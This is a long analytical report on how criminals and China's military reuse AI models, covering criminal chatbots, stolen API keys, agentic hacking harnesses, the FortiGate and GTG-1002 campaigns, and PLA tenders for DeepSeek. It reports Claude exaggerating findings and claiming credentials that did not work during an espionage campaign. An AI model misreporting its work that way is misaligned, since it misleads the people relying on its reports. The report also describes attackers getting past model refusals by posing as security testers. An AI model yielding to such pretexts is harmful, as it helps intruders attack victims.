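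There are also larger audience figures for services named WormGPT. A breach in 2026 exposed the emails, payment data and subscription levels of roughly 19,000 users, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*. Simonovich saw about 7,500 members in xzin0vich's Telegram channel, while Unit 42 saw 571 in the channel for WormGPT 4. These numbers should not be added together, because the services may share only a name and people may join a free channel out of curiosity without becoming customers. Only the Positive Technologies study gives both registrations and payments for the same service, where about one user in twenty paid.

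### "Our own model"

Many sellers say they built their model themselves. In August 2026 an account called "Optimus_Prime" advertised a service named Luciferus on the Exploit forum and claimed that it ran on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. The security company Sophos could not confirm this. Its researchers thought, with low confidence, that Luciferus was built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* reports. The seller's claim is doubtful even if the link to Qwen is wrong, because training a new large model takes data, specialists and computing power that a $35 subscription service is unlikely to have.

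Luciferus did answer requests that mainstream chatbots refuse. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer and received source code. Sophos did not run the code, so the test does not show how well the service works. The forum advertisement listed subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, but the seller's website listed them at $22, $34.75 and $47.14 under different names.

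The best-confirmed identification of the model behind a service is for Xanthorox, a chatbot that costs $300 a month. Its developer says it uses custom-built models on its own servers. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for the security company Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, and its answers named Google's Gemini, which only Google hosts, as the underlying model. Those answers alone would be weak evidence, but Google investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models in violation of its rules. Google's statement does not rule out that Xanthorox also uses other models.

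Sancho and colleagues found that Xanthorox wrote clear and effective programs, but it could not search the internet and had no information about reasonably recent security holes. The developer seemed to have used fine-tuning to remove restrictions and give it a flirtatious personality. Customers could find it without the dark web, because the developer ran a public website, a GitHub page and a YouTube channel.

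In a more ambitious case of repackaging, which Cato Networks examined in 2025, the operator of Nytheon AI combined openly published models from the Llama, Gemma, Reka and Qwen families into one service with separate tools for programming, translation and reading images. According to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*, the Llama version behind the main tool came from Hugging Face, where another user had already altered it for uncensored fiction and role-play. Researchers can therefore trace the published weights from their maker, through a hobbyist, to a criminal service. How Nytheon's customers used it is unknown. Despite having these free models, the service also relied on hosted products from Mistral, Microsoft and OpenAI for tasks such as transcribing speech.

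Prices vary widely. In 2023 Lin and colleagues found services at $5 to $199. Skulkin's more recent estimate is $20 to $50 a month for a standard subscription and $200 to $350 for a premium one, with a few offers at $1,000. In January 2026 the security company Group-IB counted at least three sellers, charging $30 to $200 a month, with more than 1,000 users. KawaiiGPT, which Unit 42 tested, is free on GitHub and has about 500 registered users, by a self-reported count. With free competition, the expensive services have to sell convenience, privacy or the claim of a secret model.

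### Stolen keys

Criminals can use leading AI models through other people's accounts. Malware that copies login data from infected computers supplies much of the trade in stolen accounts. According to the login-software company Okta, criminals sell the data in bundles called "logs", which can include customer keys for AI services and session tokens, the small files that keep a user logged in. A thief with a valid token can often get into an account without the password.

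Bitsight, a security company that followed 16 forums from February to August 2026, found a tool called MONST3R-AI that is designed to run on stolen API keys. It is an agent harness for breaking into computers, sold without a model. The buyer supplies stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, a spending limit and a list of targets. The key's owner pays for the attack, and the model company sees the owner's name on the account. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but the number comes from the seller's own dashboard and Bitsight could not verify it. A "finding" in a security scan can also be a trivial fault that is useless to an intruder.

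Others sell access without a tool. CloseRouter, a reseller that Bitsight found, charged about $0.05 for a million tokens of input to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, while the official service charged $1.12. The discount looks suspicious but does not prove theft, because a reseller can run an open-weight model on its own machines. Buyers would also have trouble telling whether the reseller had substituted a cheaper model. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes accounts new to the forums offering "brokered" keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Other members soon endorsed the sellers, but endorsements from anonymous accounts are weak evidence that a seller is reliable.

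Offers to buy can be more informative than offers to sell, because a buyer has less reason to invent a product. In August 2026 ShinyHunters, the group that reportedly failed to pay TeamPCP its share, said it wanted to buy Amazon cloud keys with permission to use Claude models, according to ZeroFox, which monitors criminal forums. The group was prepared to pay for a hosted model even though it had access to plenty of free ones.

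The company running the model can cut off both keys and wrappers, sometimes without meaning to. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three of the services that Lin and colleagues had studied stopped working. By March 2024, only four of the nine services they had obtained were still accessible, but 24 of the original 25 listings were still online, so a count of advertisements would have made the market look nearly intact.

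### Do forums trade in leaked laboratory code?

The goods that researchers have been able to examine fall into four groups, though a single product can belong to more than one.

| Goods | Documented examples | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repackaged open-weight models | The first WormGPT, the Mixtral version, Nytheon AI, the service with Mistral-7B | Leaked source code of the service |
| Resold access to hosted models | The Grok version of WormGPT, Xanthorox, stolen customer keys | Google's confirmation that Xanthorox used its models |
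| Fraud | Paid subscriptions that never arrived, invented features | Researchers' own failed purchases and leaked source code |
| Stolen laboratory code | Mistral's repositories, possibly Claude Code | Sellers' file listings and a passing mention by Sophos |

The last group has by far the least evidence. The clearest case is the offers to sell Mistral's repositories, though nobody has established that a sale took place. Sophos also mentions forum members exchanging "instances of stolen Claude code" during a discussion of an attack on Mexican government networks. The phrase could refer to the leaked source code of Claude Code, which spread openly on GitHub, or to stolen accounts for the product. In August 2026, ZeroFox saw an offer of an 8 GB dataset, not code, that allegedly came from Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers.

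The code that members do share is often already public, and the forums help people find it. Sophos found a forum administrator promoting PolyEngine, a program for hiding malware from security software, in almost the same words as a post on X the day before, with a link to GitHub. Another member recommended Metatron, a free AI assistant for testing computer security, which its makers had also published on GitHub.

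Hughes and colleagues offer an economic explanation for this pattern. Most forum criminals lack both the money and the skills for original research, so they adapt mature products that somebody else maintains. They can use free model weights or a stolen access key to write a phishing email the same evening, but they cannot do that with a laboratory's private training code. Rival developers and states have the most to gain from private code, and they have less visible ways to get it than criminal forums. The forum evidence therefore strongly suggests that ordinary cybercriminals do not depend on leaked laboratory code, but it is only weak evidence that such code does not change hands at all.

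### What members talk about

Forum members discuss mainstream chatbots more than criminal ones. A study co-written by the criminologist Benoît Dupont examined 163 threads on 21 forums from the first seven months of 2025. Of the threads that mentioned legal AI products, 52.5% mentioned ChatGPT, 27.9% DeepSeek and 19.7% Claude, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (2026). Fifty threads were about selling, requesting or reviewing criminal products, and WormGPT accounted for about a quarter of the product mentions. Many of these products were wrappers around the same mainstream models. Members complained about poor quality and worried that sellers were logging what they typed.

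Bitsight's figures show how the talk changed between February and August 2026.

| Subject | Change in mentions |
|---|---|
| AI in general | +45% |
| AI agents and related techniques | +67% |
| Getting models to ignore their safety rules | about +75% |
| Branded criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT | −8.7% |
| Phishing | −8.5% |
| Ransomware | −49% |

Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek also rose sharply. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied with requests, and some altered the weights to remove the safety training. Branded chatbots' share of AI discussion fell by more than a third in half a year, if Bitsight counted all the subjects in the same way. Criminals who can run a model themselves, or who have a stolen API key, have little reason to pay for a chatbot built on someone else's model.

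These figures only measure how often forum members mention a topic. Mentions of ransomware fell by half, and Bitsight attributes part of the drop to police action and to criminals moving into closed channels. We can't safely infer that ransomware attacks also halved, or that the use of agents rose by 67% because mentions of them did. Members may mention agents because they want to use one, sell one or complain about them. The more skilled members use "vibe coding", which means having a model write software from a plain-language description, as an insult.

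Hughes and colleagues found few signs of use. Forum members often asked for free access to criminal chatbots but seldom discussed whether the products had helped them. Beginners got more out of ready-made scripts than AI programming tools, and most people who benefited from the tools could already program. The clearest effects were in businesses that were already highly automated, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and some romance scams. Most of these findings come from threads up to December 2025, and models have become much better at programming since then. The researchers later added threads up to July 2026. Mentions of Claude rose rapidly early that year, but a mention could be about the product, its leaked code or the news.

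### Blind spots

In Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025), the security company Resecurity reports that mentions and use of malicious AI tools on criminal forums rose by more than 200% in 2024 and 2025, which it takes as a sign of rapid adoption. That percentage doesn't show how many discussions there were, since a rise from 8 threads to 24 would also be 200%. In the Cambridge archive, WormGPT never came up in more than about 25 threads at a time, and none of the 11 AI topics exceeded 100 threads in a month. These counts are probably too low, because the program that grouped the threads left many without a topic, including 43.7% in one test on a forum's AI sections. Even after a correction of that size, there would be fairly few discussions of AI among more than 100 million messages.

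Security companies that report on criminal chatbots also sell protection against them. Simonovich's report on the WormGPT variants recommends several Cato products by name, and Sancho and colleagues mention that Trend Micro sells a filter for harmful chatbot traffic. Hughes and colleagues warn that such companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. This is a reason to judge a company's tests separately from its conclusions. Unit 42 showed that two chatbots would write a ransom note and simple attack scripts, and anyone with access to the chatbots can repeat that test. It then concluded that attackers were actively using such models, but its evidence for this was mainly advertisements and membership numbers. Even so, some companies have played down the tools they examined. Trend Micro called Xanthorox underwhelming, and Positive Technologies reported that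 the hacker AI was an ordinary chatbot.

University researchers have less to sell, but they can study only what they can reach. Careful sellers may turn them away, as one did with Lin and colleagues, so the services they manage to buy probably over-represent careless sellers. Dupont suggests tracking the share of criminal products whose sellers claim to use AI, since sellers have every reason to mention it. He adds that this would measure advertising, not adoption. The share could rise while real use stayed flat if "AI-powered" became a standard phrase in criminal advertisements, as it has in advertisements for legal products.

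The largest gap in forum monitoring is that it misses people who never post. A group with a working method has no reason to explain it to strangers, and a thief who already has one wealthy customer doesn't need to advertise. Sophos notes that some criminals may be testing AI without joining the discussion. CrimeBB covers only the forums and chat channels that its collectors can enter, and Hughes and colleagues deliberately left organised crime groups and states out of their study.

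## Investigated attacks that used published agent code

Unlike forum monitoring, an intruder's recovered files or traffic records can show investigators which programs the intruder ran and against which machines. Several investigations have found intruders using openly published agent code, but they have tied almost no successful break-ins to it. The intruders who got furthest relied mainly on hosted commercial models and their own software.

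### Why a testing tool suits an intruder

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Testers have long used free programs that each do one job, such as listing the machines on a network or checking them for known flaws. The skilled work is reading one program's output and choosing what to run next, which an agent harness for security testing leaves to a model. HexStrike-AI, one such harness, can turn an instruction as vague as "exploit NetScaler" into a sequence of steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation*.

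An intruder needs the same steps as a security tester. The difference is that the network's owner has agreed to the test, which the harness cannot reliably check. A developer could make the harness require proof of permission, but anyone with the source code could delete that requirement. The company that hosts the model can refuse suspicious requests, though intruders often get past a refusal by claiming to be testers.

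### HexStrike-AI

The security researcher Muhammad Osama published HexStrike-AI on GitHub in the summer of 2025, for authorised testing and for finding flaws that companies pay rewards to learn about. On 26 August, Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, a product that manages remote access to company networks, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities* (2025). About a week later, Check Point Research warned in *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) that criminals had begun discussing attacks using the tool within hours of its release.

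The evidence for this came from forum users, who claimed to have exploited the Citrix flaws with HexStrike-AI. Some offered apparently vulnerable machines to others, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The claim that the tool cuts an attack from days to under 10 minutes also comes from the criminals, as Check Point acknowledged. Even a hacked NetScaler would be weak evidence that the tool was used. According to Red Hot Cyber, intruders were already exploiting the most serious of the three flaws and had planted backdoors on some machines, so they had a method that may have had nothing to do with HexStrike-AI.

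Most of the "more than 150 specialised AI agents" that Check Point says the tool directs are ordinary security programs that testers already used. SC Media puts the number of AI agents at more than a dozen.

Google has better evidence because it runs the Gemini models and can examine what people ask them. In February 2026 it reported that APT31, a Chinese hacking group, had tried HexStrike-AI while asking Gemini to analyse test results on particular American targets, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. In May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google described a China-linked group that had used HexStrike-AI and Strix, another published testing agent, to probe a Japanese technology firm. In both cases capable hackers tried published harnesses on real targets, but evidence of probing does not establish that they got into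 the networks.

### Villager

Villager became known for its downloads, and its link to actual attacks is the weakest of the three tools. Cyberspike, a group based in China, uploaded it on 23 July 2025 to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. Regalado and Rousseau (2025), in *Cyberspike Villager*, a report for the security company Straiker, counted 10,030 downloads by about 11 September. This total is a poor measure of how many people used it, since download counts typically include repeat downloads and automatic copying by other sites. Regalado and Rousseau also saw a rate of more than 200 downloads every three days, which would give only about 3,300 over the 50 days since release. Most of the downloads may have come in the first few days, or one of the figures may be wrong.

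The investigators had good grounds to suspect Cyberspike, Villager's publisher. Cyberspike presented its products as tools for testers, but the investigators found no sign that it did ordinary business. Its earlier product, from 2023, was a repackaged version of AsyncRAT, a program long popular with criminals for secretly controlling other people's computers. That product could record keystrokes and switch on webcams. Villager runs its tools in temporary environments that delete their activity logs after 24 hours. Such environments are common in software, but a client who pays for a security test normally wants the logs.

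There is much less evidence that Villager has been used. Regalado and Rousseau wrote that they had found it "in active use on VirusTotal", a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. An upload shows only that somebody had the file, and that person may have been a researcher or a cautious system administrator. Regalado and Rousseau describe in detail only uploads of the 2023 product, and they name no victim of Villager. Reporters nevertheless wrote that hackers were already "deploying" the tool, as in ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor*.

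Cobalt Strike, the program in that headline, is a commercial testing tool that criminals adopted on a large scale. The comparison predicts the same for Villager, which is reasonable, but the download count doesn't confirm it. Briefly's *AI-powered penetration tool downloaded 10K times* reports that Regalado himself told The Register that people could use Villager legitimately.

### CyberStrikeAI and the FortiGate break-ins

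CyberStrikeAI is the only one of the three that investigators have found on a server used in a large, successful campaign. A programmer in China who uses the name Ed1s0nZ put it on GitHub on 8 November 2025. It connects an AI model to more than 100 security programs. The programmer described the account's contents as "purely for research and learning", according to The Hacker News (2026), but the account also offered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and prompts for bypassing ChatGPT's rules.

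*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (Amazon Web Services, 2026) documents the campaign. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. FortiGates are firewalls, which guard the boundary between a company's network and the internet. The intruder got in through login pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords and no second check, such as a code sent to a phone, and didn't exploit any flaw in the devices themselves. The intruder then entered several organisations' internal networks, copied complete password databases and targeted backup servers, as attackers often do before deploying ransomware.

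Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, linked CyberStrikeAI to the campaign in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*. AWS does not mention the tool. At the address of a server that Amazon had identified, Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI's banner, the short text with which a program identifies itself to anyone who connects. It also found traffic from the server to a FortiGate device. This is good evidence that the intruder had installed the tool, but not that the intruder used it for any of the 600 break-ins. Team Cymru last saw CyberStrikeAI at that address on 30 January, almost three weeks before the campaign ended. The Hacker News went too far in reporting that the intruder had used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks".

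According to CyberInsider, a second exposed server held more than 1,400 files, apparently from the same campaign. They point to other software, including ARXON, a program the intruder had built. ARXON passed information about victims' networks to Claude and DeepSeek, which returned step-by-step attack plans. A settings file also gave Claude advance permission to run several attack programs. One log recorded work on 2,516 targets in 106 countries, far more than Amazon's 600, because the log includes all targets processed, even those where the intruder failed.

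The same intruder may have started with HexStrike-AI, a published harness. Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide* reports that it was part of an earlier phase in December 2025. If so, a person whose skill Amazon estimated as low to medium replaced published agent code with a home-made version within a couple of months, and commercial models wrote much of the software.

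Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI at 21 addresses between 20 January and 26 February, 16 of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong, and called this a sharp increase in operational use. The addresses could also belong to testers, students or curious people, since a banner doesn't show how someone is using a program. Team Cymru thought Chinese state hackers were also likely to adopt the tool, because Ed1s0nZ had shared it with a project run by Knownsec, a security company that reportedly works for Chinese intelligence and the military. Ed1s0nZ had also listed, then removed, an award from a vulnerability database that China's Ministry of State Security oversees. However, the only attacker investigators have connected to the tool spoke Russian and wanted money.

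### Hermes Agent

The clearest record of an attack using a published harness comes from Unit 42. A Chinese-speaking intruder ran Hermes Agent, a general-purpose harness from the company Nous Research, with a DeepSeek model on DeepSeek's own servers. The agent exposed the operation when the intruder told it to start a file server. It started the server in the main user folder, which made the passwords, target lists and session logs accessible from the internet.

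In a session from 7 May 2026, the agent looked for installations of one program with a known flaw, found 84 and couldn't break into any. It then compared ten other families of software, chose a widely used one and found 25,209 exposed installations in China. It sampled about 100, checked the versions on roughly 40 and identified three that were out of date. The attack also needed a page that was open without a login, and the agent found none. Unit 42 recovered no human instructions given after the original task. In the same period, the intruder, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 machines belonging to others.

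Unit 42 concluded that such attacks are viable and that the agent narrowly failed, because less careful owners would have left those pages open. That is plausible, but Unit 42's claim that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual work in minutes is harder to accept. A person spending five minutes on each of 40 machines would finish in under four hours.

### Attackers who held no weights

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 went further than any published harness is known to have gone. Anthropic named the group responsible GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that it was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. It used its own framework to connect Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary commercial product, to standard open-source security-testing programs. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the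 work, with people making four to six important decisions in each campaign. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences.

Anthropic first said Claude made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. It also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the share of the work Claude did doesn't show how much of it succeeded. Anthropic published no addresses or file fingerprints that other companies could have used to check its account.

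Even so, the case shows that attackers don't need model weights. GTG-1002 had customer accounts and a framework. The FortiGate intruder also used hosted models, and so did the operator of Hermes Agent, although anyone can download DeepSeek's weights. Running a large model privately requires expensive machines, while opening an account takes a few minutes. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes another campaign that used commercial models as components. The operator got into a district government's systems in Beijing and read government and health records.

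The company that runs a hosted model can catch attackers who use it. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts and warned the victims, and OpenAI had disabled an account probably linked to the Hermes operator before Unit 42 contacted it. Attackers may therefore switch to running open-weight models on private machines as those models improve. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are approaching the hacking ability of the leading closed ones.

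None of these investigations traced an attack to the leaked source code of Claude Code, and no such attack appears to be on public record. GTG-1002 and the FortiGate intruder could not have used it because they were active before the leak of 31 March 2026. The Hermes operator was active afterwards but used the ordinary product, and only to test connections. Intruders have little reason to prefer the leaked copy, because anyone can install the official version, which Anthropic keeps up to date. However, an altered copy would be hard to recognise from the victim's side, so a small amount of use could have gone unnoticed.

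### Should testers publish these tools?

People who publish testing agents argue that defenders need to find their own weaknesses before intruders do, that free tools help organisations that can't afford professional testers, and that attackers will have such tools anyway. But David Shipley of Beauceron Security, which trains companies' staff in security, called the open release of a tool as capable as CyberStrikeAI "irresponsible" in an article reposted on longform.social.

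The FortiGate case largely supports the claim that attackers can manage without published harnesses. An intruder with modest skills built a replacement, and GTG-1002 had its own framework. But publication probably saved the FortiGate intruder some time, if the report about HexStrike-AI is right. Published ideas may have helped too, since Amazon found that the intruder's AI-written plans cited academic research on attack agents. A harness also depends on other published work, and most of the scanning programs used in this campaign had been free for years.

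Publishing a tool helps defenders recognise it, at least when its users are careless. Team Cymru could identify CyberStrikeAI from its banner, while investigators learned of ARXON only because its maker left a server open. The advantage is limited because legitimate testers run the same software. AWS warned that finding such tools on a network does not by itself indicate a break-in.

The argument that small organisations benefit is less convincing. The FortiGate victims had open login pages and weak passwords, which a much simpler scanner would have found. An organisation that has never run such a scanner is unlikely to install an AI agent and then act on its results. None of the reports gives the number of flaws that defenders found and fixed with HexStrike-AI, Villager or CyberStrikeAI, so the main argument for publishing these tools is only plausible. The main argument against publishing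 them relies on forecasts.

On this evidence, publishing another harness that connects a model to familiar scanners adds little risk. Publishers have a weaker case for including features that help intruders much more than security testers, such as Villager's automatic log deletion. They could leave those features out and still give defenders nearly everything they need.

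## Military adoption in procurement records, papers and captured weapons

Military researchers often describe their reuse of published AI code in journals, whereas criminals try to hide theirs. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also advertise for AI suppliers on a public website. These documents show what an army wants and what its researchers have tried, but seldom what its soldiers use. Captured weapons are better evidence of use, though examiners can usually identify the chips more easily than the software.

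### ChatBIT

The best-known military adaptation of an American model is a chatbot called ChatBIT. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* how they built it to help analysts with open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news and websites. Two of the six researchers worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and the others at two civilian universities in Beijing. The team thought existing language models made up too many facts for military work, so they fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 records of military dialogue collected from the internet.

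Reports differ on whether ChatBIT was built on the first LLaMA, which leaked, or Llama 2, which anyone could download. If it was Llama 2, ChatBIT did not depend on a leak.

The base model was probably the first LLaMA. Zhang and colleagues call it "LLaMA-13B", the first model's name. The Reuters story *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) calls it Llama 2 13B but dates its release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out. Another version of the story, summarised in OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, has "Llama 13B". *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, also says that the base came from Llama 2, but it describes a model trained on one trillion tokens and introduced in a paper of February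 2023. Both details fit the first LLaMA, and Meta trained Llama 2 on twice as much text.

ChatBIT may therefore have been built on leaked weights, but this is unproven, because two of the institutions involved were ordinary universities and might have got the weights from Meta. The leak probably made little difference, because Llama 2 had been freely available for almost a year when the ChatBIT paper appeared in June 2024.

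The claims about ChatBIT's performance are weaker than the news coverage suggested. Zhang and colleagues compared it with only one other model, Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that American academics had also built on Llama. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. These scores measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, not whether the answer is true. An answer that puts a laboratory in the wrong state can match the reference in every other word, so the scores are a poor measure of invented facts, which the researchers set out to reduce. ChatBIT had also been trained on military dialogue and Vicuna presumably had not, which would raise ChatBIT's score even if it had learned only the style.

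Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. That figure, which does not measure ChatBIT, seems to come from Vicuna's makers. They had GPT-4 grade their chatbot's answers and claimed it reached about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, which was then weaker than GPT-4.

Cheung gives two examples from the paper. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese measure of how much a weapon adds to combat power. The researchers chose both examples. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities or its computing power, and they report that the researchers did not say whether it had been put into service.

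Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. This is a fair reason to doubt that ChatBIT knows much that Llama did not. But Meta had already done the training that takes trillions of tokens, and Dettmers and colleagues found that fine-tuning can succeed with far fewer examples than ChatBIT's makers had. ChatBIT's makers could also have used modest equipment, since a 13-billion-parameter model takes up about 6.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

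Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which bans military use and espionage. Meta had few ways to enforce the policy against someone who already had the weights.

Other Chinese defence researchers used Llama 2, which was openly available to download, although its terms also forbade military use. A team at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, used it to train simulated fighter aircraft to jam enemy radar. Llama produced the general jamming settings, and a smaller program that learned by trial and error adjusted the jamming from moment to moment. Cheung reports that this raised the reward score by 25 to 31%. The researchers defined that score within their own simulation, so the increase does not show that a real aircraft would survive more often. Researchers at the state arms maker Norinco explored using Llama 2 to make computer-controlled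 troops in training exercises behave more realistically.

### What the Chinese army asks for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the largest study of the PLA's purchasing, covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from January 2023 to December 2024. In each request, an army unit describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The researchers, working for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick the requests out of a larger collection. They translated the requests with the same model, then read a large subset themselves.

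The PLA wanted AI for nearly every part of its work. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another was for a library of fake video, audio and text in at least ten languages. Many requests concerned finding ships and submarines, where the United States has an advantage. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many were for prototypes and that the PLA expected some to fail.

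The 9,000 requests include some for data collection, virtual reality and other products that may contain no AI model. Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by type because many were too vague. Outsiders cannot check their examples, since the PLA's documents are no longer online and the study omits references to them.

The sample probably also overstates the role of commercial technology. The PLA published these requests partly to attract companies that had never worked for it, and the data omit classified purchases, including secret work given to old suppliers. The study is therefore good evidence that the PLA wants civilian AI, but it cannot reliably show how much of the PLA's AI is civilian. Probasco and colleagues say that one cannot tell from a request whether a supplier delivered anything that worked.

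### DeepSeek in the tenders

Most requests describe a task without naming a model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems, and PLA units then began to ask for DeepSeek models by name. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of such documents from a six-month period. In its own review in October 2025, Reuters saw a dozen tenders from that year that involved DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The two counts overlap and should not be added together. Both draw on the PLA's purchasing network, and Jamestown gave Reuters the paper's findings in advance.

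Cheung and Lau note that the network posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million over six months. Even 100 documents naming DeepSeek would be only one in 45,000 of those, so such documents are rare and researchers had to look for them. Their rarity is weak evidence of how interested the army is in AI, since armies mostly buy things like food, fuel and spare parts.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or to support propaganda and "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range (a practice network for training in attack and defence) that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent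 attack" and "intelligent penetration".

The same two phrases appear in a notice dated 10 July, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). Armies often publish several notices for one purchase, so the two notices may concern the same practice network. IANS took the notice from a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. The investigators also found an October 2024 request to run GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on a military office network and adapt it there. They identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

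Because DeepSeek's weights are public, a military unit can run the model on an isolated network and fine-tune it on secret documents without the company's help or permission. The US State Department nevertheless told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters. The House investigators suspected that Zhipu had a closer relationship with the military, since people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited its headquarters several times. They expressed only moderate confidence in this inference and did not say what the visitors discussed.

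A search of tenders for the word "Llama" can miss versions of Meta's model that carry a Chinese company's name. In May 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 processors to use with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B in modelling electromagnetic and infrared signatures. DeepSeek's reasoning model of that size is a version of Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek trained further on answers from R1. If the laboratory meant that model, it planned to use Meta's weights, and Meta's ban on military use still applied to them.

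### From a tender to a working system

A contract is better evidence of adoption than a request, but it may not be for a model. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek-related contracts that Cheung and Lau found. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose defence contracts are all for hardware, mostly built around Huawei's processors. Such a contract shows that the army has paid for machines that can run DeepSeek, but not that soldiers rely on its answers.

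A few reports describe actual products and use. In February 2025, Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that performs combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek powered it. A senior aircraft designer at AVIC said his team used DeepSeek in its research. Neither case shows use in combat, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed had been built.

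Some of the technical claims do not hold up well. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours. But 48 hours for 10,000 scenarios allows

$$\frac{48 \times 3{,}600}{10{,}000} \approx 17 \text{ seconds}$$

for each one, and no team of planners can assess a battle in 17 seconds. The system, for its part, would have handled more than 200 scenarios a second. A conventional simulation could do that, and DeepSeek may only have set it up or summarised the results. Reuters could not verify the claim.

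Chinese researchers also disagree about where DeepSeek can run. One paper that Cheung and Lau cite argues that the model can run on drones because it is only about an eighth the size of GPT-4. But the full R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 335 GB even at 4 bits each, more memory than any small drone carries. According to Cheung and Lau, specialists at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy recognised that R1 was too large and recommended V3 as more compact. However, DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the two are the same size. A small drone could carry only a much smaller model, perhaps one trained on R1's answers.

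The same specialists warned that V3 sometimes recommended over-aggressive targets. Other defence researchers complained of varying response times and of tests too small to support firm conclusions. People who have tried a system or are seriously considering it would be likely to raise such objections, so the objections are better evidence of experimentation than the praise in the same literature.

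### Copying from closed models

Military researchers can also train their own models on the output of models whose weights they do not have. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on this technique, called distillation, for *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of Jamestown had analysed over 60 of them, and Reuters verified the papers and found about two dozen more. In one paper, members of PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to do the same job inside military networks, because they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information.

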